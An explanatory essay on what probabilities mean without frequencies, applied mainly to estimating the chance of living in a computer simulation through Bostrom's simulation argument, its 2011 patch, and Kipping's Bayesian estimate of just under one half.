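# Estimating the probability of being simulated or targeted by a future AI

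## What a probability means when nothing can be counted

Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of being simulated and the probability of being targeted by a future AI without any record of past cases. Being simulated means that the world people see is a computer simulation and that they are part of it. Most of the work on this goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that either few civilizations come to run many simulations of people like us, or we are probably in one. Being targeted means that a powerful future AI picks out particular people for punishment. The best-known version of this idea is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about an AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help create it.

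An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by looking up how many similar houses burned in past years. To estimate how often worlds like ours are simulations in the same way, someone would need a collection of worlds whose status they already knew, but people have observed only this one. No AI like the basilisk has ever existed either, so nobody can count how many such AIs punished anyone. People still give probabilities for both, so the first step is to settle what those numbers could mean.

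### Credence and frequency

On the simplest frequency view, as Alan Hájek states it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the probability of an attribute in a finite group is the share of the group that has it. This works well for house fires but badly for single events. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin that is never tossed has no frequency. One can put the single event in a larger group, but then the probability depends on which group one chooses. Hájek's example is the chance that he will live to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and presumably a different share of each group reaches that age. Richard von Mises, who built his theory of probability on long sequences of events, held that "probability of death" means nothing when applied to one person.

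The alternative is to treat a probability as a credence: a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. The traditional way to pin the number down is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone who regards 20 cents as a fair price, and would as soon buy the ticket as sell it at that price, has a credence of 20% in rain, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 against. (Philosophers usually state the prize in units of utility, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.)

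A credence describes a person's uncertainty. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of someone who tosses a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, so "50% heads" expresses the ignorance of a person who hasn't looked. Likewise, this world either is a simulation or isn't, and a 30% credence that it is does not imply that the world is 30% simulated or that anything random is still going on.

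Credences are personal, but according to a well-known argument they can't be arbitrary. Suppose someone gives each of two horses a 40% chance of winning a race, but gives only a 60% chance that one of the two will win. A bettor can sell this person a ticket on each horse for 40 cents apiece and buy from them a ticket on "either horse" for 60 cents, where each ticket pays $1 if it wins. Whichever horse wins the race, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and people whose credences obey the probability axioms can't fall victim to one. The argument only rules out inconsistency, though, so a person could be either 1% or 99% sure of being simulated and still be consistent.

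The betting definition also works poorly when nobody can settle the bet. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet that the world would end, and stood to win a million pounds if it did. His stake reveals little about his credence, since he would have been unable to use the winnings. Hájek discusses a related objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, that a fair price may measure only the probability that the event happens *and* the prize gets paid. If no one could ever verify the event, a bet on it cannot elicit a person's credence. Most versions of the simulation question have this problem. One can still ask people whether they feel more or less confident of being simulated than of drawing a red ball from an urn with ten red balls in a hundred, but they have no financial incentive to answer honestly.

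### Chains and alternative routes

Many people find it hard to produce a credence for a complicated event in one go, and so they split it into steps. To do this they need conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. P(B given A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging that, and extending it to a third event, gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

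A chain estimate is a probability reached by multiplying steps in this way. The words "given A" are easy to forget, and forgetting them can change the result a good deal. Suppose a traveller can reach an island only if the train arrives on time and the ferry then sails. The train is on time on 80% of days. The ferry sails on 70% of all days, but on 85% of the days when the train is on time, because the same storms disrupt both. The chance of reaching the island is therefore 0.8 × 0.85, or 68%. Someone who forgot "given A" would multiply 0.8 by 0.7 and get 56%.

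Modest differences in the probability of each step produce large differences in the probability of the whole chain. If each of seven steps has a probability of 90%, the chain has a probability of 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. At 50% each, it falls to about 0.8%, and at 10% each, to one in ten million. Two people whose estimates differ by less than a factor of two at every step (90% against 50%) end up about sixty times apart, even if neither finds any of the other's estimates absurd.

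People are bad at estimating these products intuitively. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between betting on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and betting on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred the seven draws, even though they had a 48% chance of success and the single draw had a 50% chance. People can even rate a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. This violates the rule that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called perhaps the simplest law of probability.

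The island trip is a conjunctive case, in which every step is necessary. In a disjunctive case, any one of several routes is enough. A cellar may flood because the river rises, a pipe bursts or a drain blocks. If each has a 10% chance in a given year and they are independent, the cellar stays dry with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 73%, and floods with probability of about 27%. With seven such routes, the chance of flooding is just over 52%. Seven probabilities of 10% therefore give an overall probability of one in ten million if the event needs all seven, or slightly better than even if any one is enough.

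The choice of structure can therefore matter more than any of the numbers that go into it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two ways of modeling catastrophic risk from AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models it as six conditions that must all hold, while the AI safety researcher Nate Soares models it as a set of conditions any one of which can cause disaster. Both models are simplifications, since a disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds by itself. If the first two conditions each have a probability of 50%, the third has a probability of 10%, and all three are independent, the probability of disaster is 32.5%. Someone who multiplied correctly but considered only the two-condition route would have said 25%.

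### Learning from evidence

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a credence when evidence arrives. The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

A drawer holds ten dice. Nine are fair, and one is loaded so that it shows a six half the time. Someone takes out a die at random, throws it twice and gets two sixes. The prior for "loaded" is 1/10, and a loaded die gives two sixes with probability 1/4, so the product is 0.025. The prior for "fair" is 9/10, and a fair die gives two sixes with probability 1/36, so the product is also 0.025. P(E) is the sum of the two products, 0.05, so the posterior for "loaded" is 0.025/0.05, or one half. If only one die in a hundred were loaded, the same two sixes would raise the credence in "loaded" from 1% to only about 8%.

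The evidence is the same for both drawers, and the priors make the difference. We can get the prior for dice by counting what is in the drawer, but the prior for the claim that this world is a simulation has to come from somewhere else. One candidate is the principle of indifference, the economist John Maynard Keynes's name for the rule that possibilities we have no reason to tell apart get equal probability. Its results depend on how we list the possibilities. Heads gets one half if the list is heads and tails, but one third if the list also includes the coin landing on its edge.

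### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Some economists have doubted that numbers belong in such cases. Frank Knight gave the classic statement of this view in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), while trying to explain where business profits come from. He reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot form such a group, generally because the situation is too close to unique.

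Knight gives the example of a champagne producer who cannot tell which bottles will burst, but who can treat the breakage as a fixed cost because a nearly constant share of them do. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such constant rate to use. He makes an estimate from what he can measure, and he may also judge how far to trust that estimate. Knight wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that this second judgment looks like a probability because people state it as a fraction, but it is not based on a table of similar cases.

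The simulation and AI questions are much further from anything that can be counted than the factory is. But Knight's position is less strict than its reputation. He thought that cases ranged by degrees from homogeneous groups to unique events. He also conceded that for a single decision taken by itself, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls must bet as if the chances were even, whatever the true mix. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty outright. In a passage that the economics site Mises Wire quotes, he proposed treating people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

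The blogger Scott Alexander defends a similar view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin with a suspected but unknown bias, and an unidentified process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into two bins, arbitrarily labeled "heads" and "tails". The right probability for heads is 50% in each case, although one knows a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the third. He argues that a probability expresses the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much thought or evidence is behind it can ask. Refusing to give numbers also loses information, since "unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, and a space agency might act differently on each.

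This seems right about the coins, but it is less clear that it carries over to cases where people cannot agree on how the thing works, which researchers on long-range policy describe as deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, a paper on planning, also includes disagreement about where the system ends and which outcomes matter. For the two questions here, deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the list of outcomes or their probabilities. People in that state can still give a number, but two people's different numbers may reflect different models of the world, and averaging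 them would not obviously produce a better estimate. RAND's Robert Lempert argued in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that, under such conditions, predictions used in policy can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

### Calibration

For many one-off events, a forecaster's track record can show that their probabilities aren't arbitrary. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Each election is unique, but a forecaster can make predictions about hundreds of them. If they gave 200 candidates a 10% chance each, about 20 should have won. If 60 won, the forecaster's "10%" should have been closer to 30%. Alexander gives the example of the forecasting team Samotsvety. He writes that when its members give something a 17% chance, it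 happens about 17% of the time, and that a client who replaced their figure with another would do worse on average.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose half of a long list of claims are true. A forecaster who gives every claim 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which claims are true. A second forecaster who gives 90% to every true claim and 10% to every false one is badly calibrated, because the 90% claims always come true, but is closer to the truth on every question. Calibration is also hard to check for small probabilities, because a forecaster would have to make tens of millions of predictions at one in ten million before anyone could expect even a few to come true.

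This test can't be applied to the questions at issue here. An election forecast can be scored on a known date, but the claim that this world is a simulation has no such date. The claim that some future AI will punish particular people could in principle be confirmed, but without a deadline it can't be proved false, because the punishment could always come later. Even if either question were resolved, it would add only one result to the record, and a single result is compatible with almost any credence other than 0 or 1.

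The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record on other subjects. Knight had noted that when a situation is unique, one can group a single person's judgments across all sorts of situations, instead of grouping similar situations, and see how often that person is right. Alexander relies on much the same idea when he extends the case for forecasters' numbers from impeachments to AI, though he grants that people should hold the AI numbers more lightly. But Knight thought of this ability to judge correctly as belonging to "a more or less defined field of prediction". A good record on elections is evidence about a forecaster's next election forecast, but no tally can settle how much it supports the same forecaster's credence in being simulated.

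## Bostrom's formula for the share of minds that are simulated

Nobody can count how many worlds like ours are simulations, so Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, asked what would have to be true for most people like us to live in one. He reasoned that if advanced civilizations run a great many simulations of their own past, simulated people will vastly outnumber the original ones, and each of us should expect to be simulated. He concluded that at least one of three things is true, only one of which is that we live in a simulation.

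### What it would take to simulate a mind

The argument depends on substrate-independence, the assumption from the philosophy of mind that minds can run on different materials. A silicon computer could then be conscious if it did the right processing. Bostrom needs only a fairly weak version, that a computer would have experiences if it copied the processing of a human brain in enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He doesn't assume that every program that talks and acts like a human is conscious. He assumes the weaker version without arguing for it. Anyone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious can reject the argument here, because on that view there would be no conscious simulated people to count.

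A future civilization would also need enough computing power to run the simulations. One estimate of the brain's processing, extrapolated from a piece of the retina, is about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor simulation, would take very roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on principles that engineers already understand, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could run an ancestor simulation in one second with about a millionth of its capacity.

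Bostrom's range for the number of operations needed to simulate human history looks slightly low. If 100 billion people live for 50 years each, they have about 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds of experience between them, which would take roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations to simulate. The difference hardly matters, because even the top of that range would take the planetary computer less than a ten-thousandth of a second at full capacity.

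These figures cover only the brains. Simulating every particle in the universe would take far more computation, and Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, grants that this may be infeasible but argues that nobody would need to do it. A simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant galaxies in compressed form and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked through a microscope, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. If someone noticed an inconsistency, the simulator could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

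### The formula

Suppose that a share p of all civilizations at our level reach technological maturity, a stage at which they have most of the technology that is known to be physically possible. (Bostrom calls this stage "posthuman".) Suppose also that mature civilizations run an average of N ancestor simulations each, and that an average of H people live in a civilization before it matures. For every civilization at our level there are then H original people and, on average, pNH simulated ones. The simulated share of all these people is:

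f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

H cancels out. (The paper uses f_P for p and f_sim for f.) The product pN is the average number of ancestor simulations per civilization, including civilizations that run none. If that average is one, half of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

N depends both on how many mature civilizations want to run ancestor simulations and on how many each of those runs. Bostrom therefore splits it into f_I, the share of mature civilizations that are interested, and N_I, the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs:

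f = (p × f_I × N_I) / (p × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose 1% of civilizations mature, 1% of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. The average is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulations per civilization, and the simulated share is 100/101, or about 99%. If each interested civilization runs only a thousand, the average is 0.1 and the share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

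| Civilizations that mature (p) | Mature ones that are interested (f_I) | Simulations each of these runs (N_I) | Simulated share (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 1% |

Bostrom thinks that N_I is enormous, because running a huge number of simulations would take only a minute part of a mature civilization's computing power. The simulated share can then be small only if p or f_I is tiny, so at least one of the following must hold:

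1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Civilizations could fail to mature without dying out soon, either by staying near our level for a very long time or by collapsing and never recovering. A universal lack of interest in running ancestor simulations is harder to imagine, because a few exceptions could produce an enormous number of them. Mature civilizations might regard these simulations as immoral because of how much suffering they would contain, but Bostrom points out that they would also have to stop every wealthy individual who disagreed from running one.

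Harris suggests in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that self-preservation would keep mature civilizations from running simulations. Simulated people might build simulations of their own, whose inhabitants might do the same, and the original computer would have to run all of them. A civilization that started a simulation might therefore overload the computer it was itself running on, or prompt that computer's owner to switch it off. Since no civilization can be sure it is not in a simulation, Harris expects civilizations in general to avoid the risk.

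This is a reason to lower f_I, but even a very small f_I can leave the simulated share high. Suppose that 10% of civilizations mature, that all but one in a million of these are too cautious to run simulations, and that each exception runs a billion. The average is then 100 simulations per civilization, and the simulated share is still 99%. The share is low only if practically everyone accepts Harris's argument, or if the few who are unpersuaded run far fewer simulations than they could.

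### From a share to a credence

It takes another step to get from "99% of people like us live in simulations" to "I should be 99% confident that I do". Bostrom calls the rule he uses here a "bland indifference principle". Suppose someone knows that a share x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and has no information that makes their own experiences any more or less likely than other people's to be among the simulated ones. Their credence in being simulated should then be x:

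Cr(simulated given f = x) = x

Bostrom supports this with an analogy. Suppose x% of people carry a certain sequence in their junk DNA that has no known connection with anything they could notice about themselves. Someone who hasn't had a DNA test should be x% confident of carrying it, even though the carriers all have different lives and thoughts. Bostrom also imagines everyone betting on whether they are in a simulation. If almost everyone is, then almost all of those who follow the principle and bet that they are simulated will win, and almost all of those who bet the other way will lose. Finally, if everyone lived in a simulation, each person could be certain of it, so it seems reasonable for credence to approach certainty as the simulated share rises toward 100%.

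Bostrom's principle is narrower than Keynes's principle of indifference. It applies only when we know how many people of each kind there are but not which of them we are. It doesn't tell us how likely civilizations are to mature, so it avoids a problem with Keynes's principle, whose results depend on how one lists the possibilities.

Much depends on the condition that people have no relevant information about themselves, and David Chalmers and Joseph Carlsmith have examined whether our particular observations violate it. Bostrom thinks a few people may have such information. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked him whether his own good fortune made him think a simulation more likely. Bostrom answered that people whom simulators would be especially likely to simulate should think it somewhat more likely that they are simulated, and gave Donald Trump and Elon Musk as more extreme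 cases. This reasoning holds only if some simulations contain a few conscious people and fill in everyone else more crudely. He doesn't think the effect is large. In 2003 he had calculated that simulations of a single mind would have to be about 100 billion times as common as complete simulations before most simulated people lived in them.

A common objection is that we may come early in history, before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom grants that this is possible but replies that simulated people also see a world in which nobody has built any yet. If everyone who sees such a world guesses that they came before the simulations, nearly all of them will be wrong.

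Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, rejects the principle altogether. He compares the simulation hypothesis with the idea that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow. That idea fits all our evidence so far, but we give it almost no credence because we assign a very low prior to worlds in which our ordinary methods of finding things out would fail. Schwarz thinks simulated worlds are among these, so we should not divide our credence equally among all the simulated and original people we might be.

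Schwarz adds an argument about Boltzmann brains, brains that form from random fluctuations of matter, with false memories. If physics implied that most minds with experiences like ours were Boltzmann brains, indifference would lead us to conclude that we probably are too. But if we are, we have never seen a planet or a laboratory, and we have no reason to believe the physics we started from. He would rather give up indifference than physics.

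Bostrom answers the charge that his argument undermines itself in this way. He says that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we aren't, our evidence about what computers can do is reliable and the argument works as before. But the second half of that answer still relies on the bland indifference principle. Someone with Schwarz's priors could accept that 99% of people with experiences like theirs are simulated and still be confident of being in the other 1%. If everyone with those experiences reasoned the same way, 99% of them would be mistaken. Schwarz can reply that rational people sometimes have bad luck, and that we don't give up on induction just because it would mislead some possible people.

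### The 2011 patch

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, reported a mathematical mistake in Bostrom's original paper. The formula uses a single average population, H, for all civilizations. But ancestor simulations copy only the histories of civilizations that mature, and those might have had unusually few people.

For example, suppose that only two civilizations ever exist. One has 990 billion people and never matures. The other has 10 billion people before it matures, and then runs ten simulations of its history. There are then 100 billion simulated people and 1,000 billion original ones, so the simulated share is 9%. But p is one half and N is ten, so the formula gives 5/6, or 83%. With more extreme numbers, most civilizations could mature and run simulations while most people were still original, and all three alternatives would be false.

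Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One is to assume that the populations don't differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that a limit of one million is enough. They think this is a very weak assumption. If civilizations that run simulations typically have at least 100 billion people before doing so, those that don't would need an average of more than 100 million billion people to exceed the limit. Even with 20 billion people alive at a time, that would take about 100 million years, and one would expect a species like ours to have matured or died out by then.

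The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. It ranks people by how close their birth was to the invention of the first processor that ran at one megahertz. Any history that includes such a processor and enough births contains exactly one person with, for example, rank one billion, however many people lived in it. If we count only people with that rank, a civilization with a huge population no longer counts for more than a small one, and the simulated share once again depends on how many histories are simulated.

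*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* claims that both repairs contain serious errors, found during an attempt to write them out in formal logic. It offers corrected versions but says they are much less impressive than the originals seemed, partly because the originals used vague terms for size. The complaint about vagueness has some force. The appendix to the patch sets the threshold for "almost certainly" living in a simulation at a simulated share of 99%, whereas "almost no civilizations" sounds like a prediction of doom. A reader who had one in a billion in mind would think the proof supports a much stronger claim than it does.

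### Why there is no single number

The formula gives the simulated share for any particular p and N, but nobody knows their true values. Someone estimating the share therefore has to calculate it for each pair of values they consider possible, then average the results, weighting each by how likely they think that pair is.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that almost no civilizations mature, a 30% chance that some mature but almost none are interested in running simulations, and a 20% chance that neither is true, in which case they expect 100 simulations per civilization. The simulated share is practically zero in the first two cases and 99% in the third, so their credence in being simulated should be 0.2 × 0.99, or about 20%. Averaging the number of simulations before applying the formula would be a mistake, because it gives 0.2 × 100 = 20 simulations per civilization and a credence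 of 95%.

Once simulations are common, their exact number barely affects this person's credence that they are simulated. If they expected a billion simulations per civilization instead of 100, it would rise only from 19.8% to 20%. Their credence depends almost entirely on how likely they think it is that civilizations mature and want to run simulations, and the argument doesn't provide those probabilities.

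Evidence can still change these credences. If humanity came close to maturity without meeting any great danger, the possibility that almost every civilization fails to reach it would become less plausible. If the person in the example ruled that possibility out and kept the other two in the same proportion, their credence in being simulated would double to 40%. Bostrom makes the same point without numbers, and in the 2003 paper he adds that if we ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in one.

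Elon Musk arrived at his best-known figure by leaving out this averaging. Answering a question at a technology conference, he said that forty years earlier video games consisted of Pong, with two rectangles and a dot, and that now millions of people could play together in photorealistic worlds that improved every year (The Washington Times, 2016). He reasoned that games people couldn't tell from reality would run on billions of computers and set-top boxes, so the odds that we are in base reality, the one world that is not a simulation, are "one in billions" (quoted in Felton, 2026, *Prominent people have more reason to believe we live in a simulation*).

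In the formula, this means assuming billions of simulations per civilization. The original share is 1/(pN + 1), so if pN is a billion, it is about one in a billion. The astronomer David Kipping told Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* that Musk is right if one assumes that the first two alternatives are false, and asked how anyone could assume that. Someone who gave one of those alternatives a 1% chance of being true would have to give at least about a 1% chance to being in base reality, which is ten million times one in a billion. Better graphics are also little evidence of whether the characters in a game could be conscious.

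Musk has since given a very different number. Kiến Thức's *Elon Musk nói 50% khả năng thế giới là mô phỏng* reports that, in an interview released in October 2026, he said a physicist had told him 0% and a computer scientist 100%, and that he leaned toward 50%. That estimate gives the two answers equal weight, regardless of the reasons behind them.

Bostrom has been more cautious. At the end of his 2003 paper, he thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which would make the probability of living in a simulation about a third. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), he wrote that "something like 20%" seemed quite reasonable. He gave the same figure to the journalist Tierney for *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch* (2007), and described it as only a gut feeling. Tierney put his own odds higher, perhaps above even, because he thought that civilization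 would probably survive and that its gamers would want to run simulations.

In a 2025 interview for Young and Profiting's *How Entrepreneurs Can Win in an AI-Dominated World*, Bostrom declined to give a number, saying he tends to "punt" on the question. He assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and worries that anything more exact would suggest false precision. He has noticed that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which one. He thinks many of them, if not all, are overconfident.

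Bostrom is also skeptical of estimates that give each hypothesis equal probability. When Kipping did this with two hypotheses, Bostrom told Scientific American that one could just as well give a third to each of his own three alternatives, or divide the possibilities differently and get any result one liked. The same objection applies to the even split Bostrom recommended in 2003.

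## Kipping's Bayesian estimate of just under one half

Bostrom's formula gives a credence only if one already has probabilities for his three alternatives. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, used the principle of indifference to assign those probabilities. He concluded that the probability of being simulated is slightly below one half, however many simulations there are.

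### Averaging over two hypotheses

Kipping merges Bostrom's first two alternatives, that almost no civilizations mature and that almost no mature ones want to run simulations, because he thinks nobody simulates conscious people in either case. He calls the merged claim the physical hypothesis. He uses "simulation hypothesis" for the rival claim that some civilization does run such simulations. Even if that claim is true, we might live in the one base reality rather than in a simulation.

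He then applies Bayesian model averaging, which means averaging a claim's probability under each model, weighted by the probability that the model is correct given the evidence. Let s be the prior for the simulation hypothesis, and let R be the total number of realities if it is true, counting the base reality and every simulation. R − 1 of these are simulated, so someone who is equally likely to be in any of them has a probability of (R − 1)/R of being simulated. Under the physical hypothesis the probability is zero. The average is:

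P(simulated) = s × (R − 1)/R + (1 − s) × 0 = s(R − 1)/R

Since (R − 1)/R is always less than 1, the result is less than s. With s = 0.5 and R = 1,000, it is 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.4995, or 49.95%. With a billion realities, it is closer to 50% but still below it. Musk's "one in billions" comes from the same formula with s set to 1.

The weights in the average should be posterior probabilities, so Kipping has to check whether any evidence favors one hypothesis. He first considers only the evidence in Descartes' "I think, therefore I am", that we are thinking beings in some kind of reality. He gives this a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor (the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other) is 1, and the two hypotheses remain equally likely.

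### Realities inside realities

Kipping's fuller model allows simulated civilizations to run simulations of their own. The base civilization runs λ simulations, and each simulated civilization has a probability p of running another λ, down to a last generation. The generations must end because all the computing power comes from the base reality, and each civilization divides its share among its simulations. If the base reality is generation 1, each later generation g contains pᵍ⁻² × λᵍ⁻¹ realities.

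Suppose each civilization that runs simulations runs ten, half of the simulated civilizations run their own, and the fourth generation is the last:

| Generation | Realities | Run simulations | Run none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 311 | 31 | 280 |

Four fifths of these realities are in the last generation, where nobody has enough computing power to simulate a conscious person. Kipping credits the physicist Sean Carroll with noticing that we start by assuming people can simulate realities, yet conclude that we probably live in one where they can't. Kipping thinks this is only partly a contradiction, because people in the last generation could still build detailed simulations without conscious inhabitants, and might arrive at the same argument by doing so.

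Kipping next updates on the fact that humanity hasn't simulated any conscious people. This fact is certain under the physical hypothesis. Under the simulation hypothesis, its probability is about 90%, because 280 of the 311 realities run no simulations. The Bayes factor is 0.9, and the posterior for the simulation hypothesis falls from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The base civilization in this model always runs simulations, so if the simulation hypothesis is true, anyone in a reality without them must be simulated. The probability that we are simulated is therefore also about 47%, down from 49.8% before this evidence. If each civilization ran a thousand simulations instead of ten, that probability would be about 49.97%.

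This step seems mistaken because it treats a civilization that hasn't run simulations yet as one that never will. The model includes every reality that will ever exist, and a base civilization that will run simulations has a long history before it starts. So the fact that we have run none so far doesn't show that we aren't the base civilization. The mistake makes little difference to the result, since the evidence barely changes the probability either way.

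### If humanity began to run simulations

The probability would change much more if we ran such simulations ourselves. That would refute the physical hypothesis, and the half of our credence we had given it would move to the simulation hypothesis. In the example, we would then have to be in one of the 31 realities that run simulations. Thirty of these are simulated, so the probability that we are simulated would rise from 47% to about 97%. One sentence in Kipping's paper states this result the wrong way round, but the equation is clear.

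The jump depends on simulated civilizations running simulations too. If none of them could, only the base civilization would ever run simulations, so starting to run them would prove that we were the base civilization. Kipping's equation gives this result when there are only two generations. If just one of the base civilization's simulations ran its own, and those ran none, the probability that we were simulated would be 50% once we started running simulations.

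Harris also doubts that succeeding in running a simulation would be clear evidence that we are simulated. If we are, our attempt can fail because the computers simulating us run out of computing power, which can't happen in base reality. Success therefore counts against our being in a simulation that prevents further ones, although it fits well with our being in one that allows them. Harris thinks simulators worried about their own safety would prevent them, so he leans toward treating success as evidence that we aren't simulated.

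Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that running simulations need not raise the odds that we are simulated. He imagines a base civilization that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more, after which the process stops. About 99% of all these worlds contain no simulations. Someone who discovers simulations in their own world therefore learns that it is unlike most simulated worlds, which is evidence that it is base reality.

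Both effects are present in Kipping's model. In the 311-reality example, if the simulation hypothesis is true, running simulations raises the probability of being in base reality tenfold, from 1/311 to 1/31. The refutation of the physical hypothesis outweighs this because Kipping gave that hypothesis half his credence. Someone already almost sure of being simulated would have little credence in the physical hypothesis to lose, and could end up slightly less sure of being simulated.

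### Why one half?

With any large number of realities, the answer is practically equal to the prior, and the prior depends on how one divides the possibilities. Bostrom accepted that Kipping's result is compatible with the simulation argument, but objected to the even prior. Compared with an even split among Bostrom's three alternatives, merging two of them raises the prior for simulations from a third to a half without any new evidence. Other divisions are just as easy to think of:

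| Possibilities with equal probability | Prior (s) | Probability of being simulated if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations; simulations | 1/2 | 49.95% |
| Civilizations don't mature; mature ones aren't interested; simulations | 1/3 | 33.3% |
| Civilizations die out; they stagnate; mature ones aren't interested; simulations | 1/4 | 25.0% |
| No simulations; simulations by beings like us; simulations by other species | 2/3 | 66.6% |

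This is a general problem with indifference. Suppose a letter is in one of three drawers. If we consider each drawer separately and treat the letter as equally likely to be in it or not, each drawer gets one half and the total is 150%. We can fix this by treating the three drawers as the basic possibilities and giving each one third, because the drawers are similar. But "civilizations die out" and "mature civilizations aren't interested" aren't comparable in the same way.

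Using a continuous scale doesn't help, because the result then depends on which scale one chooses. Someone who considers every value of the simulated share from 0 to 100% equally likely gets an average of 50%. If they know no more but instead consider every average number of simulations per civilization from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, and put each number through Bostrom's formula, they get about 99.3%.

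The best defense of Kipping's division is that his calculation depends only on whether simulations exist. The result is the same whether they are missing because of extinction or a lack of interest, so one can argue that these two reasons shouldn't count as separate possibilities. He told Scientific American that indifference between hypotheses is the default "when you don't have any data or leanings either way". In the paper he also separates the Bayes factor, which doesn't depend on the prior, from the final odds, so anyone who prefers another prior can put it into the formula.

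But most people who have thought about the question do have leanings. Kipping suspects that an even prior is too generous to the simulation hypothesis, because it is much more complex than the physical hypothesis, and he describes one half as the most that anyone could reasonably assign. This appeal to simplicity is questionable, because the physical hypothesis requires that no civilization ever simulates conscious people, even though some might have both the means and a reason to do so. That is a stronger claim than either of the alternatives Kipping merged, since Bostrom's "almost none" allows a few exceptions that run enormous numbers of simulations. Someone who thinks such exceptions are likely can reasonably choose a prior well above one half.

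Schwarz gives simulated worlds a very low prior, far below Kipping's. He also thinks the Bayes factor favors ordinary reality by more than Kipping allows, because he expects that most programs that generated experiences at all would generate poorer and more chaotic ones than ours. He rejects the reply that simulators would want rich and coherent experiences, saying that we have no right to assume anything about their aims, or even that anyone is running the programs.

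In *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Aaronson objects that such calculations start from a base reality about as large as the universe we see through our telescopes, and then consider the simulations within it. Any universe that simulated ours would presumably be bigger, so the simulators wouldn't be our descendants. Aaronson thinks we should start with a prior over our position in the whole chain of simulations, but that we don't have such a prior.

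Magnelli (2024), in *There is no "probability" we are simulated*, goes further and rejects any figure between 0 and 1. A simulator could write a program whose inhabitants could not obtain any relevant evidence. To rule this out, he argues, we would need information about the simulator, and having it would already imply that a simulator exists. The last step doesn't follow, because someone can accept an assumption such as "if anyone is simulating us, they are probably curious about their own past" without believing that simulators exist. Magnelli has a stronger objection, which is that these estimates simply assume simulators are much like us.

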